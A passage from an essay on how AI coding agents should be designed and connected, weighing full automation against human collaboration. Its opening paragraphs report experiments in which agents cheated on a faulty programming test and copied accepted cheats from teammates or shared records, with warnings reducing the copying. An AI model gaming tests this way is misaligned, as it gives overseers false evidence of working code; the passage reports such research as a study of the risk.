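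These results give developers some reason to have agents work separately whenever their tasks allow it. Working separately suits identical jobs done in parallel, which counts in favour of autonomy. If the company has 40 databases to migrate, no agent needs to read another's unfinished scripts. But isolation alone would not have removed the cheating. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included the sentence about what would be accepted, so an agent with no teammates can still respond badly to the way people score it.

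Connections between agents carried corrections as well as faults. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning, the number fell to 12, and after two, to 2. A warning in the team's chat worked well, but a note in the shared record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference. Once the record had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

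These details fit the view that designers should give agents only as much of each kind of connection as they need. For example, agents that migrate related databases could share lists of affected programs and have a channel for warnings, without access to one another's rejected work. The results do not show that such a design would work elsewhere, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

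The choice of model made at least as much difference as the connections between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other researchers have found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than one of OpenAI's, so no company's models can be relied on not to copy. Several of these models seldom cheated alone, so a developer who tests each agent by itself would miss the problem.

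### What buyers want, and the case for automation

A company that pays for an agent usually wants to stop thinking about the job. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher surveyed at OpenAI would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests how much people value work they can hand over. A developer may lose customers if its agent asks for more attention than a rival's, even if the agent's migrations turn out slightly better.

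The demand is often justified. Autor and Manyika, an economist at MIT and an executive at Google, generally favour collaboration, but they write that it "is not intrinsically better than automation". Few people would want to guide a lift to the right floor or approve each gear change in a car. An automatic gearbox works as a closed system, and most drivers lose nothing by not knowing what it does. Once agents are good enough, many steps that now seem to call for human judgement may need as little human involvement as a gear change.

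The checking rule lets us quantify this argument. For the agent that is right 95% of the time, a human check saves 1.2 hours per job and takes half an hour, a net gain of 0.7 hours. Raising the agent's reliability to 99% would save 1.6 hours per job and require none of the engineer's attention. Halving the failure rate twice is therefore often a better use of a developer's effort than building a better approval screen, and it also helps customers who would have ignored the screen.

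Autor and Manyika object to automation that does not quite work. In their view, a tool that still needs a human expert to prevent a catastrophe falls short as automation and will probably also be a poor collaborator. They cite a study of an AI system for reading chest scans that outperformed two thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The system could not use the medical histories that radiologists relied on, and a radiologist who disagreed with it could only accept or reject its answer.

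They draw a similar lesson from Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off as designed, and a startled crew with little recent practice faced at least nineteen warnings and cautions. The crew then stalled an aircraft that could still fly. By contrast, a head-up display leaves the pilot flying and combines readings from many instruments into one picture. Airlines have had fewer damaged tails and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the aircraft lands itself. The comparison may not be entirely fair, since pilots may use the two systems in different conditions, but it is a case of less automation producing better results at a task a machine can do.

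In August 2025, Autor and Manyika also predicted that AI would not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. OpenAI's success rates doubled in seven months, which makes that timetable look doubtful for software. But their test does not depend on the timetable. For any step, a developer can ask whether a person will have to rescue the agent. In the migration, the answer is probably no for the copying and yes for the switch.

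In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) dispute that demand settles the matter. They argue that nothing in the technology itself favours automation; developers choose it, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science, and could choose other directions. They do not oppose automation in general, but they think too much research goes into replacing people and too little into the different technical problems of working with them.

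One of those problems is to build what Unger and Narayanan call white-box agents, which reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. This is hard because most training data contain finished products without the steps that led to them. Programming is an exception, because public repositories record how software changes over time. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs in a form that only computers can read. They expect programmers in that world would feel replaced, and that most other professions are now heading for a similar position.

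Speed also affects whether engineers and agents can work interdependently. If an agent takes 20 minutes to answer each question, the engineer is delegating to it rather than having a conversation. Faster agents could make real exchanges possible for an engineer who works with one agent. But they would also produce more work per hour to follow, which would make things harder for an engineer responsible for forty.

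In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues against the closely related attempt to design AI that makes workers more valuable. Tadepalli argues that whether a technology replaces workers or raises demand for them depends on the economy, not on how engineers design it. If automation makes a product much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers than before. This is a good reason to doubt that white-box agents will protect jobs. But developers should judge these agents on whether they would produce better migrations or make mistakes easier to catch, and Tadepalli's argument doesn't bear on either.

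Unger and Narayanan describe their proposals as tentative, and the trials with editable plans give only weak evidence that visible steps improve the result. But interdependence conflicts with demand less than it seems to. A buyer who wants a migration to run unattended does not want to be needed overnight, and an agent that needs no help can still change course if someone in the finance department notices that a spreadsheet is missing from its list.
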